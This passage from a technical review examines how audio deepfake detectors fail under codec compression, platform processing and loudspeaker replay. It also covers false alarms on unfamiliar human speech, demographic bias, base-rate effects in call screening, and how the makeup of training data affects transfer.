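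Abdullah and colleagues also passed the test clips through seven neural codecs. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the baseline's EER averaged 6.9%, ranging from 0.75% with DAC to 21.1% with WavTokenizer. They conclude that neural codecs do far more damage than conventional ones, but on the same dataset AASIST had an average EER of 7.5% with neural codecs and 13.1% with conventional compression at 12K, the lowest bitrate.

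The worst results came from detectors trained on codec-processed speech. Researchers have little speech from codec-based services, so some pass human recordings through a neural codec, label the result "fake" and train detectors on it. This helps detectors catch speech from codec-based generators. XLS-R-2B, a two-billion-parameter detector trained this way, had EERs of about 3.7% on two collections of such speech, compared with 21.8% and 29.4% for the baseline. But when researchers compressed both human and synthetic clips with neural codecs, its average EER rose from 0.15% to 30.2% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, from 1.3% to 27.8% on In-the-Wild and from 1.0% to 51.2% on Fake-or-Real.

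The likely reason is that the detector learned to treat codec traces as proof of a fake. A genuine voice message could then trigger a false alarm if the app that sent it uses a neural codec. However, Abdullah and colleagues report only EERs, which do not show whether the errors were false alarms or misses. The codec-trained detectors also differ from the others in the rest of their training data, so the labels may not explain the whole effect.

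Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed only the human speech or only the synthetic speech to measure each kind of error separately. At low bitrates, the DAC and EnCodec codecs made AASIST more likely to classify human speech as synthetic, but not to classify synthetic speech as human. X-Codec had the opposite effect and hid traces of synthesis. The kind of error therefore depends on which neural codec is used.

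When DAC compressed both real and fake speech to 0.5 kilobits per second, an extremely low rate, AASIST's EER was 63.5% and RawNet2's was 25.7%. Kim and colleagues then added small trainable parts to DAC and trained them to preserve the evidence that AASIST uses. The EERs fell to 13.7% and 13.2%, even though RawNet2 was not used in the training. This could help if a messaging service adopted the modified codec, but a person who wants to hide a fake can choose a different one. Another limitation is that the training and test clips both came from ASVspoof 2019 LA.

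Abdullah and colleagues changed the detector instead. They passed both human and synthetic training clips through codecs, kept the original labels, and penalised the network if its internal description of a clip changed after compression. These are the EERs of the baseline and of a version trained with all seven neural codecs:

| Test data | Training | Uncompressed | MP3, AAC or Opus at 12K | Neural codecs |
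|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | Baseline | 0.34% | 7.97% | 6.92% |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | Seven codecs | 1.13% | 3.14% | 5.15% |
| Fake-or-Real | Baseline | 11.35% | 35.78% | 41.93% |
| Fake-or-Real | Seven codecs | 2.24% | 7.38% | 9.82% |
| In-the-Wild | Baseline | 8.28% | 25.13% | 23.53% |
| In-the-Wild | Seven codecs | 18.04% | 25.56% | 23.44% |

The gains on Fake-or-Real are large and extend to MP3, AAC and Opus, which were not in the training data. On In-the-Wild, the same training more than doubled the EER on uncompressed clips and did not help on compressed ones. Ignoring codec traces removes a useful clue for detecting codec-based generators, and results on these generators were mixed. The EER rose from 21.8% to 31.3% on one collection and fell from 29.4% to 23.1% on the other.

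Training with a single codec, Higgs Audio V2, avoided the loss on In-the-Wild, where the EER on uncompressed clips was 7.3%, but it helped much less on Fake-or-Real, where the EER under neural codecs averaged 30.9%. A developer who tested only on ASVspoof 2019 LA would have had little reason to expect either difference.

### Clips from seven social media platforms

A clip that moves from one website to another may go through several rounds of compression. *ASVspoof 2021* simulated this by applying two codecs in succession. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real examples: 18,168 genuine and 6,361 fake clips of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from YouTube, Bilibili, Facebook, X, Rednote, Douyin and TikTok. These are some of the EERs:

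| Detector | Type | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | CNN | 7.9% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| RawNet2 | CNN with recurrent layer | 6.0% | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| AASIST | CNN with graph layers | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | Pretrained | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | Pretrained | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| ALLM4ADD | Audio language model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |

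The networks without pretraining had already failed on In-the-Wild, and on ML-ITW the pretrained detectors lost nearly all their advantage over them. The EER of XLS-R with AASIST varied considerably with the training data, from 27.7% to 49.4% across eight training sets, and even the lowest of these is far too high.

Li and colleagues attribute the errors to unfamiliar languages, newer generators and the platforms' processing, but their test cannot separate these causes. Language is unlikely to be the main cause, because ML_SSLFG had an EER of 5.1% on In-the-Wild, which is entirely English, and 45.0% on the English part of ML-ITW. Its EER for individual languages ranged from 1.4% for Hebrew to 80.4% for French, though some languages have few clips.

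The mix of genuine and fake clips also differs between platforms. About 92% of the YouTube clips are genuine, while 86% of the Douyin clips are fake. If a detector gives higher scores to all clips from one platform because of that platform's compression, this imbalance can raise or lower the overall EER. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers counted a clip as fake if its maker said so or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker. To measure the effect of the platforms, somebody would have to upload the same clips to each one and compare the detector's scores before and after.

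### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

For re-recording, such a comparison exists. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played genuine and synthetic clips through loudspeakers and recorded them with microphones, using 109 different combinations. The synthetic clips came from four text-to-speech models and covered six languages. These are the EERs on the same material before and after playback:

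| Detector | Original clips | Re-recorded clips |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, public version | 10.6% | 24.8% |
| The same, retrained on ODSS | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| The same, retrained with room responses | 2.2% | 11.1% |

RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST are the older kind of network, and the last three rows concern a pretrained detector. ODSS, a public dataset of synthetic speech, was the best of the five training sets the researchers tried.

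Playing clips aloud and re-recording them mainly made the fakes harder to detect. At a fixed threshold, the detector retrained on ODSS still accepted 97.7% of the re-recorded human clips as real, compared with 98.3% of the originals. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 59.4% for XTTS v2 and from 82.6% to 40.7% for Bark, two of the four text-to-speech models.

Re-recording probably makes fakes harder to detect because the room, loudspeaker and microphone blur or filter out the traces that the detector needs. The worse a re-recording sounded, the more fakes the detector tended to miss. Noise does not seem to be the cause. When Müller and colleagues added artificial noise to the original clips at SNRs of 15 to 40 dB, the share of fakes caught changed by at most about three percentage points for any of the four models.

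When the researchers applied room impulse responses to the training clips, the EER on re-recorded clips fell from 18.2% to 11.1%, and the detection rate for XTTS v2 rose from 59.4% to 73.6%. This is close to a best case, because the impulse responses came from the same 109 set-ups as the test recordings. A forensic examiner would rarely know which room and loudspeaker somebody had used. The results for Fake-or-Real's re-recorded version were much better, but its training clips had been re-recorded too.

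A detector can also mistake human speech for synthetic speech. Müller and colleagues report that a detector trained on older datasets, in which the fakes were often noisier than the genuine clips, can learn to associate poor sound with synthesis. Such a detector labels nearly every re-recorded clip synthetic, including the human ones.

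## Why is genuine speech from new sources mistaken for synthetic speech?

Human speech can cause a false alarm even if it has not been compressed or re-recorded, because the speaker, speaking style or recording equipment may be unlike any in the genuine training clips.

### What a detector does with speech unlike its training data

Detectors are trained to separate two sets of examples, but this training doesn't determine how they classify speech that resembles neither set. In ASVspoof 2019 LA, every genuine clip is a sentence that a VCTK speaker read aloud in a quiet room, while the synthetic clips vary from one generator to another. A detector can do well on such data by accepting whatever sounds like VCTK and labeling everything else synthetic. It would then mislabel a real person arguing in a meeting or talking on a busy street. If the genuine clips are varied and the fakes are all of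 a few kinds, a detector can instead do well by accepting whatever doesn't sound like a known fake.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, compared these two situations. They trained the same classifier, built on WavLM, on two datasets and tested it on four-second pieces of In-the-Wild. The last column is calculated from the published thresholds:

| Training data | Genuine clips | Synthetic clips | Main error at a threshold of 0.5 | Threshold that balances the errors |
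|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 and 2021: few speakers, over 100 generators | 53,552 | 861,304 | False alarms | 0.96 |
| ASVspoof 5: many speakers, 16 generators | 50,131 | 273,176 | Misses | 0.03 |

The first detector gave human speech such high scores that it was reasonable to label a clip synthetic only if it scored at least 0.96, compared with 0.03 for the second detector.

The first dataset also has 16 synthetic clips for each genuine one, compared with about five in the second, and a classifier trained on a higher proportion of fakes tends to give higher synthetic scores. In theory, this difference would explain only about a sixth of the gap between the two thresholds on the paper's logarithmic scale. The datasets differ in other ways too, such as their codecs, so speaker variety may not explain all of the remaining gap.

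The same pattern may explain why two detectors that combine XLS-R with AASIST made opposite errors on In-the-Wild. Zhou and Wang trained theirs on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Schäfer and Steinebach trained theirs on ASVspoof 5, and it mostly missed fakes.

### Nine kinds of genuine speech

A single EER for a mixed test set can hide a high false-alarm rate on one kind of human speech. Suppose a test contains 9,000 clips of people reading aloud, 1,000 clips of interviews and 10,000 fakes. At some threshold, the detector flags 2% of the read clips and 30% of the interview clips as fake, which makes 480 false alarms, or 4.8% of the genuine clips. If it also misses 4.8% of the fakes, the EER is 4.8%, which doesn't show the 30% false-alarm rate on interviews.

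In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) show that the larger subset also controls the threshold. In their example, the errors for one pair of subsets balanced at a threshold of −3.78. Replacing one of the two with a third subset moved the threshold to 1.95. With all three together, it was −3.67, close to the first value. The threshold moved towards 1.95 only when they kept no more than a tenth of the subset they had earlier replaced.

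Their solution is to compute a separate EER for every combination of genuine speech and generator. With nine kinds of genuine speech and 164 generators, this gives 1,476 EERs. To summarise them, they report the average and the maximum for each kind of genuine speech:

```
Worst EER for genuine speech k = max over all generators m of EER(k, m)
```

They use the maximum because someone who wants to deceive a detector can choose the generator it handles worst. They recommend against combining the nine maxima into one number because a newsroom cares more about news recordings than audiobooks.

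They tested three detectors built on XLS-R. The table shows two of them. Detector A was trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and detector B also learned from resynthesised speech:

| Genuine speech | A, average EER | A, worst EER | B, average EER | B, worst EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK | 1% | 40% | 1% | 31% |
| LibriSpeech, clear audiobooks | 5% | 85% | 3% | 43% |
| EmoFake, emotional speech | 7% | 91% | 4% | 57% |
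| LibriSpeech, noisier or accented | 8% | 86% | 10% | 69% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11% | 95% | 7% | 73% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11% | 94% | 14% | 90% |
| In-the-Wild | 12% | 93% | 8% | 65% |
| FakeAVCeleb, interviews | 20% | 98% | 12% | 75% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, interviews | 22% | 98% | 12% | 72% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so the differences between rows must come from the human speech. VCTK was the easiest for both detectors, as expected, because their training data is based on it and the test may include some of the same speakers. Clear audiobook recordings, which are also read speech, were the next easiest.

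Kwok and colleagues suggest that interviews are hard for detectors because people speak quickly and in noisy public places. The interviews also come from online videos, so compression may have contributed. The microphone's effect is easier to isolate in the meetings, because both microphone set-ups recorded the same conversations. Moving from headsets to a distant microphone doubled detector B's average EER but left detector A's unchanged.

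The worst EERs need more caution because each depends on a single generator, which may differ between rows, and a maximum can rise but not fall as researchers add generators. An EER of 98% means that the detector rated nearly all the fakes from one generator as more human than the interviews. With VCTK as the genuine speech, detector A's worst EER was 40%, so at least one generator was hard to detect even against familiar human speech.

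### AUDETER

*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset, lets researchers change the human speech while keeping the generators the same. It contains more than 4,500 hours of synthetic speech, about three million clips, generated with 11 text-to-speech models and 10 vocoders. Each human recording is matched with versions of the same words from all of these systems.

Wang and colleagues report that detectors trained on earlier datasets raise many false alarms on unfamiliar human voices. Their main results are EERs, which do not separate false alarms from misses, but one experiment does isolate the effect of the human speech fairly well. They trained XLS-R with AASIST on crowdsourced human recordings and the output of a single text-to-speech model. They then tested it on the output of all the text-to-speech models, first with new crowdsourced recordings and then with recordings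 from the US Congress. These are the average EERs:

| Model used in training | Crowdsourced speech | Speech from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fish-Speech | 9.7% | 51.0% |
| SparkTTS | 10.0% | 48.2% |
| VITS | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| F5-TTS | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| XTTS | 17.8% | 66.9% |

The detectors performed at or below chance when the human speech came from a new source, even though both tests used the same generators. The words had also changed, but new sentences from the crowdsourced collection had raised the EER by at most 0.6 percentage points. The words could still account for a little of the rise, because speeches in Congress may differ more in style and length from the crowdsourced sentences than one set of those sentences does from another.

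Training on more varied speech helped considerably. Wang and colleagues retrained two XLS-R detectors on both sources of human speech and all 21 synthesis systems, then tested them on In-the-Wild. The EER fell from 7.46% to 4.17% for one and from 10.46% to 5.05% for the other, reductions of 44% and 52%. With the same synthesis systems but only the crowdsourced human speech, the EERs were 12.1% and 23.7%. The second human source therefore made a large difference, though adding it also added more synthetic clips. These are the best EERs for each set-up, and if the researchers picked them by their results on In-the-Wild, they are somewhat too low.

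When Wang and colleagues also used augmentation, the EERs on In-the-Wild fell to about 2%. The much smaller RawNet2 improved only from 37.8% to 27.1%. But the retrained detectors did not do better everywhere:

| Test data | XLS-R with AASIST, original | Retrained | XLS-R with layer selection, original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| SONAR | 46.1% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 14.6% |
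| DFADD | 11.9% | 27.7% | 7.5% | 22.8% |

Retraining more than doubled the error rate on DFADD, a dataset of speech from diffusion and flow-matching models. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to generators that leave unusually strong traces, which the detector learns in place of more general ones. Holding back speech from two such generators until a second stage of training lowered the first detector's equal error rate on DFADD to 6.3%.

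### A low EER with a useless threshold

A detector can separate genuine from synthetic speech perfectly and still flag every genuine clip from a new source if its threshold is too low for that source. For example, if all the genuine clips score between 0.6 and 0.8 and all the synthetic clips score above 0.9, the equal error rate (EER) is 0%, because a threshold of 0.85 would make no mistakes. But if the detector's threshold is set at 0.5, it flags all the clips as synthetic.

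The detector that Zhou and Wang tested rejected many genuine clips but missed very few fakes. On In-the-Wild, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine clips and missed 0.3% of the fakes at the same threshold. On part of ASVspoof 2021, it rejected 33.9% of the genuine clips and missed 0.2% of the fakes, and its equal error rate (EER) was 7.9%.

A user with labelled recordings from the new source could move the threshold. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that need no labels. A common one, which rescales the new scores by their average and spread, raised the false-alarm rate on In-the-Wild to 89.9%. The most successful one treats the quarter of clips with the most human-sounding scores as genuine and the quarter with the least human-sounding scores as fake, then fits a boundary between them. It reduced the false-alarm rate to 47.3% but missed 1.5% of the fakes.

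On ASVspoof 2021, the same correction made the detector accept every fake. About 96% of those clips are synthetic, so the correction was used to separate two quarters that were both almost entirely fake. No correction reduced the combined error on both datasets.

### Ten fakes in 1,000 calls

Most tests contain far more fakes than a user would meet. Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 calls, of which 1% are synthetic, and that its detector has a 5% error rate on both classes:

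| Calls | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 990 human | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| 10 synthetic | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The bank gets about 50 false alarms for the 9 or 10 fakes it catches, so only 16% of the flagged calls are synthetic. The general formula is:

```
Share of alarms that are correct = p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )
```

Here p is the share of calls that are synthetic, d is the share of fakes caught and f is the false-alarm rate. If one call in 1,000 were synthetic, 2% of the alarms would be correct. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. At the 78.7% false-alarm rate that Zhou and Wang measured, the bank would flag 779 of its 990 human callers.

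Their most successful correction could also go wrong here, because it would assume that 250 calls, a quarter of the total, are fake when at most 10 of them could be synthetic.

Whether 50 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged callers. Asking 59 callers another security question takes little time, but blocking 50 customers to stop nine or ten fraudsters may not be worth it. The same people may also be flagged repeatedly, because if a detector flags someone for their voice or telephone, calling back will probably not help.

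### Age, gender, accent and stuttering

In 2024, Yadav and colleagues looked for groups of speakers whom detectors flag more often than others. They tested six detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA on human speech from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, and kept the threshold that gave each detector its EER on the ASVspoof test data. These are the false-alarm rates of four of them for speakers with US accents:

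| Detector | Men, 20s | Women, 20s | Men, 30s | Women, 30s | Men, 60s | Women, 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 27.0% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 28.7% | 17.3% |
| PS3DT, a spectrogram transformer | 74.9% | 52.5% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 76.3% | 64.7% |
| ResNet with MFCCs | 85.4% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 82.1% | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| TSSDNet, a waveform CNN | 98.3% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 92.0% |

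The other two detectors flagged more than 99% of the clips in every group. So the main problem with most of these detectors was that they flagged nearly everyone in an unfamiliar corpus. A detector that flags everyone has no gap between groups, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a detector works well.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors are biased against men, teenagers, people in their 60s, and speakers with South Asian or Australian accents. The evidence on gender is mixed. PS3DT misclassified men's genuine speech as synthetic much more often than women's at every age, but the best detector, which uses wav2vec 2.0, did so slightly more often for women than for men in their 20s and 30s.

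Its results vary more by accent. Among women in their 20s, it flagged South Asian speakers 52 percentage points more often than Canadians, and Australians 40 points more often. But among men of the same age, Australians had the lowest false-alarm rate of the five accents, so an Australian accent can't explain both results.

Individual speakers and their microphones might explain the differences between demographic groups. One volunteer can record many clips for Common Voice, so a few people may account for much of a group's result. Yadav and colleagues drew five random samples from each group, found that the results barely changed, and concluded that demographics were responsible for the differences. But for US women in their 20s, each sample contained 31,000 of about 31,500 available clips, so the five samples were bound to be almost identical. Counting speakers instead of clips would be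 a better test.

The result for people who stutter has a similar weakness. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the genuine ASVspoof clips with podcast recordings of stuttering speech, the average EER of the six detectors rose from 5.3% to 36.3%. But the detectors were trained on ASVspoof, so the comparison changes the recordings as well as the speakers. At the fixed threshold, the detectors flagged an average of 82% of the stuttering clips as synthetic, about the same as the 81% for fluent US men in their 20s on Common Voice.

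The detector with wav2vec 2.0 is the exception, flagging 70% of the stuttering clips as synthetic, more than twice its rate for any US group in the table. Stuttering may well be part of the reason, but the podcasts the clips came from may be too. Testing the detector on fluent guests of the same podcasts would help separate the two effects.

### Gender balance in the training data

An unequal false-alarm rate could come from unequal training data. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, tested this in July 2026 by varying the mix of women's and men's speech from ASVspoof 5. They trained 384 detectors, each on one of the dataset's 32 kinds of synthetic speech. These are the average EERs of the detectors based on WavLM when they met the same kind of fake in the test:

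| Training speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| All of the women's, 25% of the men's | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| All of the women's, 50% of the men's | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| All of the women's, 75% of the men's | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| All of both | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Men only | 5.1% | 2.8% |

The gender with less training speech had the higher error rate for 31 of the 32 kinds of fake speech. This is good evidence that the gender balance of the training speech affects error rates, and it could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether detectors favour women or men. Using all the speech from both genders gave the smallest gap, but both error rates were higher than with three-quarters of the men's speech.

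The effect was much weaker on unfamiliar fakes. Average EERs were 30% to 32% for both women and men, whatever the mix, and the average gap was 1.5 to 2.0 points. The low error rates on familiar fakes are probably optimistic, because Fursule and colleagues expect that the same speakers appear in the training and test data.

They also conclude that WavLM makes the gender gap three to four times as large as log spectrograms do, and suggest that its pretraining is responsible. That conclusion depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. When trained only on women's speech, the spectrogram detectors had EERs of 0.13% for women and 0.77% for men. This gap is smaller than WavLM's in percentage points, but the men's error rate is nearly six times the women's, compared with 1.7 times for WavLM.

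Fursule and colleagues then tried six ways of setting the threshold, most of them with separate thresholds for women and men. The average EER gap was 1.317 points every time, even when they used the test labels, because moving a threshold doesn't change either group's EER.

Setting separate thresholds for women and men can change how often genuine callers are mistaken for synthetic ones. One method reduced the average difference in false-alarm rates between women and men from 1.5 percentage points to 0.01, but it increased the difference in the share of fakes caught from 1.2 points to 3.0. It also requires the detector's operator to know each speaker's gender before judging the recording.

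## Which training data make a detector transfer better?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect human speech from more places, add more generators, or make more clips with the generators already in use. Huang and colleagues found that variety usually helps more than quantity, and *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (Yi, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the same. *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict them, because its best detector was trained on one vocoder and outperformed detectors trained on six. All three studies used detectors built on XLS-R.

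### Sources and generators at a fixed budget

Huang and colleagues varied the sources and the generators in separate experiments. In the source experiment, they took 10,000 human clips from each of eight corpora, four in English and four in Chinese, and made 40,000 synthetic clips from each corpus with four text-to-speech models. In the generator experiment, they used only two English corpora, VCTK and LibriTTS, and 40,000 clips from each of 16 generators. Seven of the generators were text-to-speech systems, three were voice-cloning systems, and six were vocoders that resynthesised human recordings.

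The researchers could then vary the sources of the clips while keeping the training set the same size. A set of 50,000 clips could come entirely from one corpus, or an eighth of it could come from each of the eight. They trained every detector for the same number of steps, with one genuine clip for every four synthetic ones. They repeated each setting three times with different random choices of corpora or generators, and averaged the results over ten test sets.

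Detectors trained on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources did better than those trained on all the data from one source. In the other experiment, training on only 2,500 clips from each of the 16 generators gave the best overall result. More clips helped when there were few sources or generators, but the benefit soon levelled off.

Training on more sources consistently lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5. Adding more generators strongly raised accuracy but had a less consistent effect on the EER. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied human speech helps the detector recognize genuine speech, while varied fakes help it label fakes with confidence. Part of the gain in accuracy may arise because some of the test sets, such as ASVspoof 2019 LA, are mostly synthetic, so a detector can gain accuracy there just by flagging more clips as fake.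 The detector that Pham and colleagues trained on few speakers and over 100 generators did flag too many clips as fake.

To combine the two measures, Huang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the EER and the error rate at the fixed threshold:

```
Combined error = 2 · EER · (1 − accuracy) / ( EER + (1 − accuracy) )
```

The combined error is the harmonic mean of the EER and the fixed-threshold error rate, so rates of 10% and 30% give 15%, compared with an ordinary average of 20%. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number, so a detector that ranks clips well but has a badly placed threshold gets a lower combined error than it would with an ordinary average.

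The combined error fell approximately as a power law:

```
Combined error ≈ a · N^(−b)
```

N is the number of sources or generators, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, each doubling of N cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.3, for example, going from one generator to two would cut the error by about 19%, and so would going from eight to 16.

The power law fits closely, but the fit uses only four values of N for sources and five for generators. It also comes from the experiments with all the available clips, in which eight sources supply eight times as much data as one. The power law therefore describes the joint effect of more variety and more data. The sets of 50,000 clips are better evidence for the effect of variety alone.

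Even results on those sets may not isolate the effect of adding sources. Some of the eight corpora also supplied human speech for the test sets. AISHELL-3 supplied it for three Chinese sets, and VCTK for ASVspoof 2019 LA. Training on more sources therefore made it more likely that some of the training and test speech came from the same corpus. Adding sources could also add a second language.

### Capping and reweighting a pool of datasets

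Most developers combine existing datasets, which differ greatly in size. Huang and colleagues pooled 12 of them in stages and found that adding data could make a detector worse on a particular test. When they expanded the pool from six datasets to eight, the average EER fell from 6.5% to 4.4%, but the EER on ADD 2023, a Chinese dataset, rose from 12.6% to 16.2%. One of the two additions was SpoofCeleb, which has more than 1,900 hours of training speech and probably dominated the pool.

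Their solution is to treat each combination of source and generator as a group and limit how much any group contributes. In the simpler version, they keep at most a fixed number of clips per group and discard the rest. In the other version, they keep every clip but change how often training draws from each group:

```
Weight of a group = min(clips in the group, cap)^(1/τ)
```

The number τ, called the temperature, makes the weights more equal as it rises. Suppose that a pool has three groups of synthetic speech and the cap is 2,500. The percentages show how much of the synthetic training speech comes from each group:

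| Group | Clips | Simple pooling | Cap only | Cap and τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK, generator A | 50,000 | 90.1% | 45.5% | 36.7% |
| VCTK, generator B | 5,000 | 9.0% | 45.5% | 36.7% |
| LibriTTS, generator C | 500 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 26.6% |

With one human clip for every four synthetic clips from the same corpus, the capped set would have 1,250 human clips from VCTK and 125 from LibriTTS. With reweighting, training would draw each of generator C's clips about 72 times as often as each of generator A's, so the detector could memorise individual clips from a very small group.

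The next table compares single datasets with different ways of using the 12-dataset pool. ODSS contains English, German and Spanish speech.

| Training data | Hours | Average EER on ten test sets | In-the-Wild | ODSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 only | 25 | 12.06% | 7.50% | 29.63% |
| Fake-or-Real only | 48 | 13.53% | 15.39% | 28.07% |
| All 12 datasets, simple pooling | 6,400 | 3.29% | 1.21% | 6.57% |
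| At most 100 clips per group | 40 | 3.43% | 1.63% | 4.88% |
| At most 500 clips per group | 200 | 2.77% | 1.34% | 3.85% |
| At most 2,500 clips per group | 800 | 2.69% | 1.24% | 3.90% |
| Reweighted, cap of 2,500 and τ = 5 | 6,400 | 2.34% | 1.16% | 3.44% |

Training on about 200 hours of selected speech gave a lower average EER than training on all 6,400 hours, and took half as many steps. But only two of the ten test sets, In-the-Wild and ODSS, came from datasets that contributed no training clips, and on In-the-Wild the 200-hour selection did slightly worse than simple pooling. Over 90% of the total improvement came from ODSS and ADD 2023. The method therefore needed far less data with little or no loss of accuracy, but the evidence that discarding clips improves transfer is weaker.

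The comparison with single datasets is more convincing. A detector trained on 40 hours from 12 datasets had a far lower EER than one trained on 48 hours of Fake-or-Real, even on the two separate test sets. The exact cap seems to matter little, since caps of 500, 2,500 and 12,500 clips all gave average EERs between 2.69% and 2.77%.

### Fifty-three generators and 63,000 clips

Yi and colleagues varied the amount of training data while keeping all the generators. They trained XLS-R with AASIST on 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of two training sets. With SpeechFake-BD, an English and Chinese dataset, performance on other datasets was usually best at 20% (about 141,000 clips). With ASVspoof 5, it was best at 10% or 20% (at most about 36,000 clips). Adding more clips from the same generators beyond these amounts often raised the EER.

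They suggest that the detector overfits to the generators it knows. Longer training could have the same effect. They kept the training settings the same, and if these included the number of passes through the data, the detector trained on the full set received five times as many weight updates as the one trained on the 20% subset. They also used development clips from the training dataset to choose among versions of each detector, and those clips would not reveal worse performance on other datasets. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of training steps in their scaling experiments and found only that extra clips soon stopped helping.

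Yi and colleagues then built a composite set with 1,000 synthetic clips for each of 53 generation methods from four datasets, and added 10,000 human clips. These are the EERs of detectors trained on the composite and on each full training set. VoiceWukong and FSW are collections meant to resemble real use, and FSW comes from social media:

| Training set | Clips | Generators | In-the-Wild | VoiceWukong | FSW | Average |
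|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 63,000 | 53 | 2.1% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 13.0% |
| SpeechFake-BD | 704,862 | 30 | 2.6% | 26.3% | 23.6% | 17.5% |
| SpoofCeleb | 2,540,421 | 10 | 3.6% | 23.6% | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| CD-ADD | 106,563 | 5 | 9.8% | 25.2% | 29.9% | 21.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 182,357 | 8 | 17.2% | 32.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% |

The smallest set gave the best result on every test, although its error rates on VoiceWukong and FSW would still be far too high for practical use. The number of generators alone cannot explain the differences between the sets, since CD-ADD did better than ASVspoof 5 with fewer generators.

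The composite differs from the other training sets in more than its number of generators. Its fakes derive from the human recordings behind four datasets, so their sources are also more varied. A fifth of SpeechFake-BD usually transferred better than the whole, so the full set is not the fairest comparison. Class balance differs too, with 5.3 synthetic clips per genuine one in the composite and between 8 and 10 in three of the other sets. But CD-ADD has a ratio of 4.8 and still did much worse, so balance alone does not explain the composite's advantage.

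All the human clips in the composite come from SpeechFake-BD, while 23,000 of its fakes come from the other three datasets. A detector trained on it could mistake the recording conditions of those three datasets for signs of synthesis. The composite still did best, but human clips from all four datasets might have improved it further.

### One vocoder against six

Garg and colleagues worked mainly with resynthesised speech. They trained a separate detector on the copies from each of WaveFake's seven vocoders, then seven more on mixtures of six, leaving out a different vocoder each time.

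For testing they built ShiftySpeech, a benchmark with more than 3,000 hours of synthetic speech. In the main tests, they passed human recordings from six sources through 12 vocoders, nine of which none of the detectors had met. These are the average EERs:

| Vocoders in the training data | Average EER |
|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 9.1% |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 14.6% |
| Full-band MelGAN | 16.3% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 17.6% |
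| MelGAN | 18.0% |
| MelGAN-L | 18.9% |
| WaveGlow | 32.4% |
| Six vocoders, without HiFi-GAN | 14.8% |
| Six vocoders, without one of the others | 13.6–14.6% |

The detector trained on HiFi-GAN had an EER ranging from 1.2% on Japanese read speech to 17.2% on YouTube recordings, the hardest source for every detector. Across the seven detectors each trained on one vocoder, the average EER was 7% on Parallel WaveGAN and 35% on BigVGAN, the hardest vocoder to detect. Vocoders that sounded better were generally harder to detect. The correlation between EER and a program's estimate of sound quality ranged from 0.58 for YouTube speech to 0.89 for audiobooks.

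Garg and colleagues also varied the number of speakers from one to ten while keeping the number of clips constant. They used HiFi-GAN and audiobook readers from LibriTTS, and trained five detectors for each number of speakers. These are the average EERs on three of the sources:

| Speakers in training | Audiobooks | Celebrity interviews | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 19.3% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 14.8% | 24.9% |
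| 3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The study concludes that four training speakers may be enough, but the apparent gain from three to four depends largely on one bad run. On celebrity interviews, four of the five detectors trained on three speakers had equal error rates of 8% to 9%, and the fifth had 32%. All ten speakers were reading audiobooks, so each additional speaker added a new voice but little variety in recording conditions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether adding people recorded in meetings, cars or television studios would have helped.

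A detector may not work best on voices of the same gender as its training speaker. The main HiFi-GAN detector was trained on one woman's voice but did worse on British women than on British men, with average EERs of 9.8% and 7.0%.

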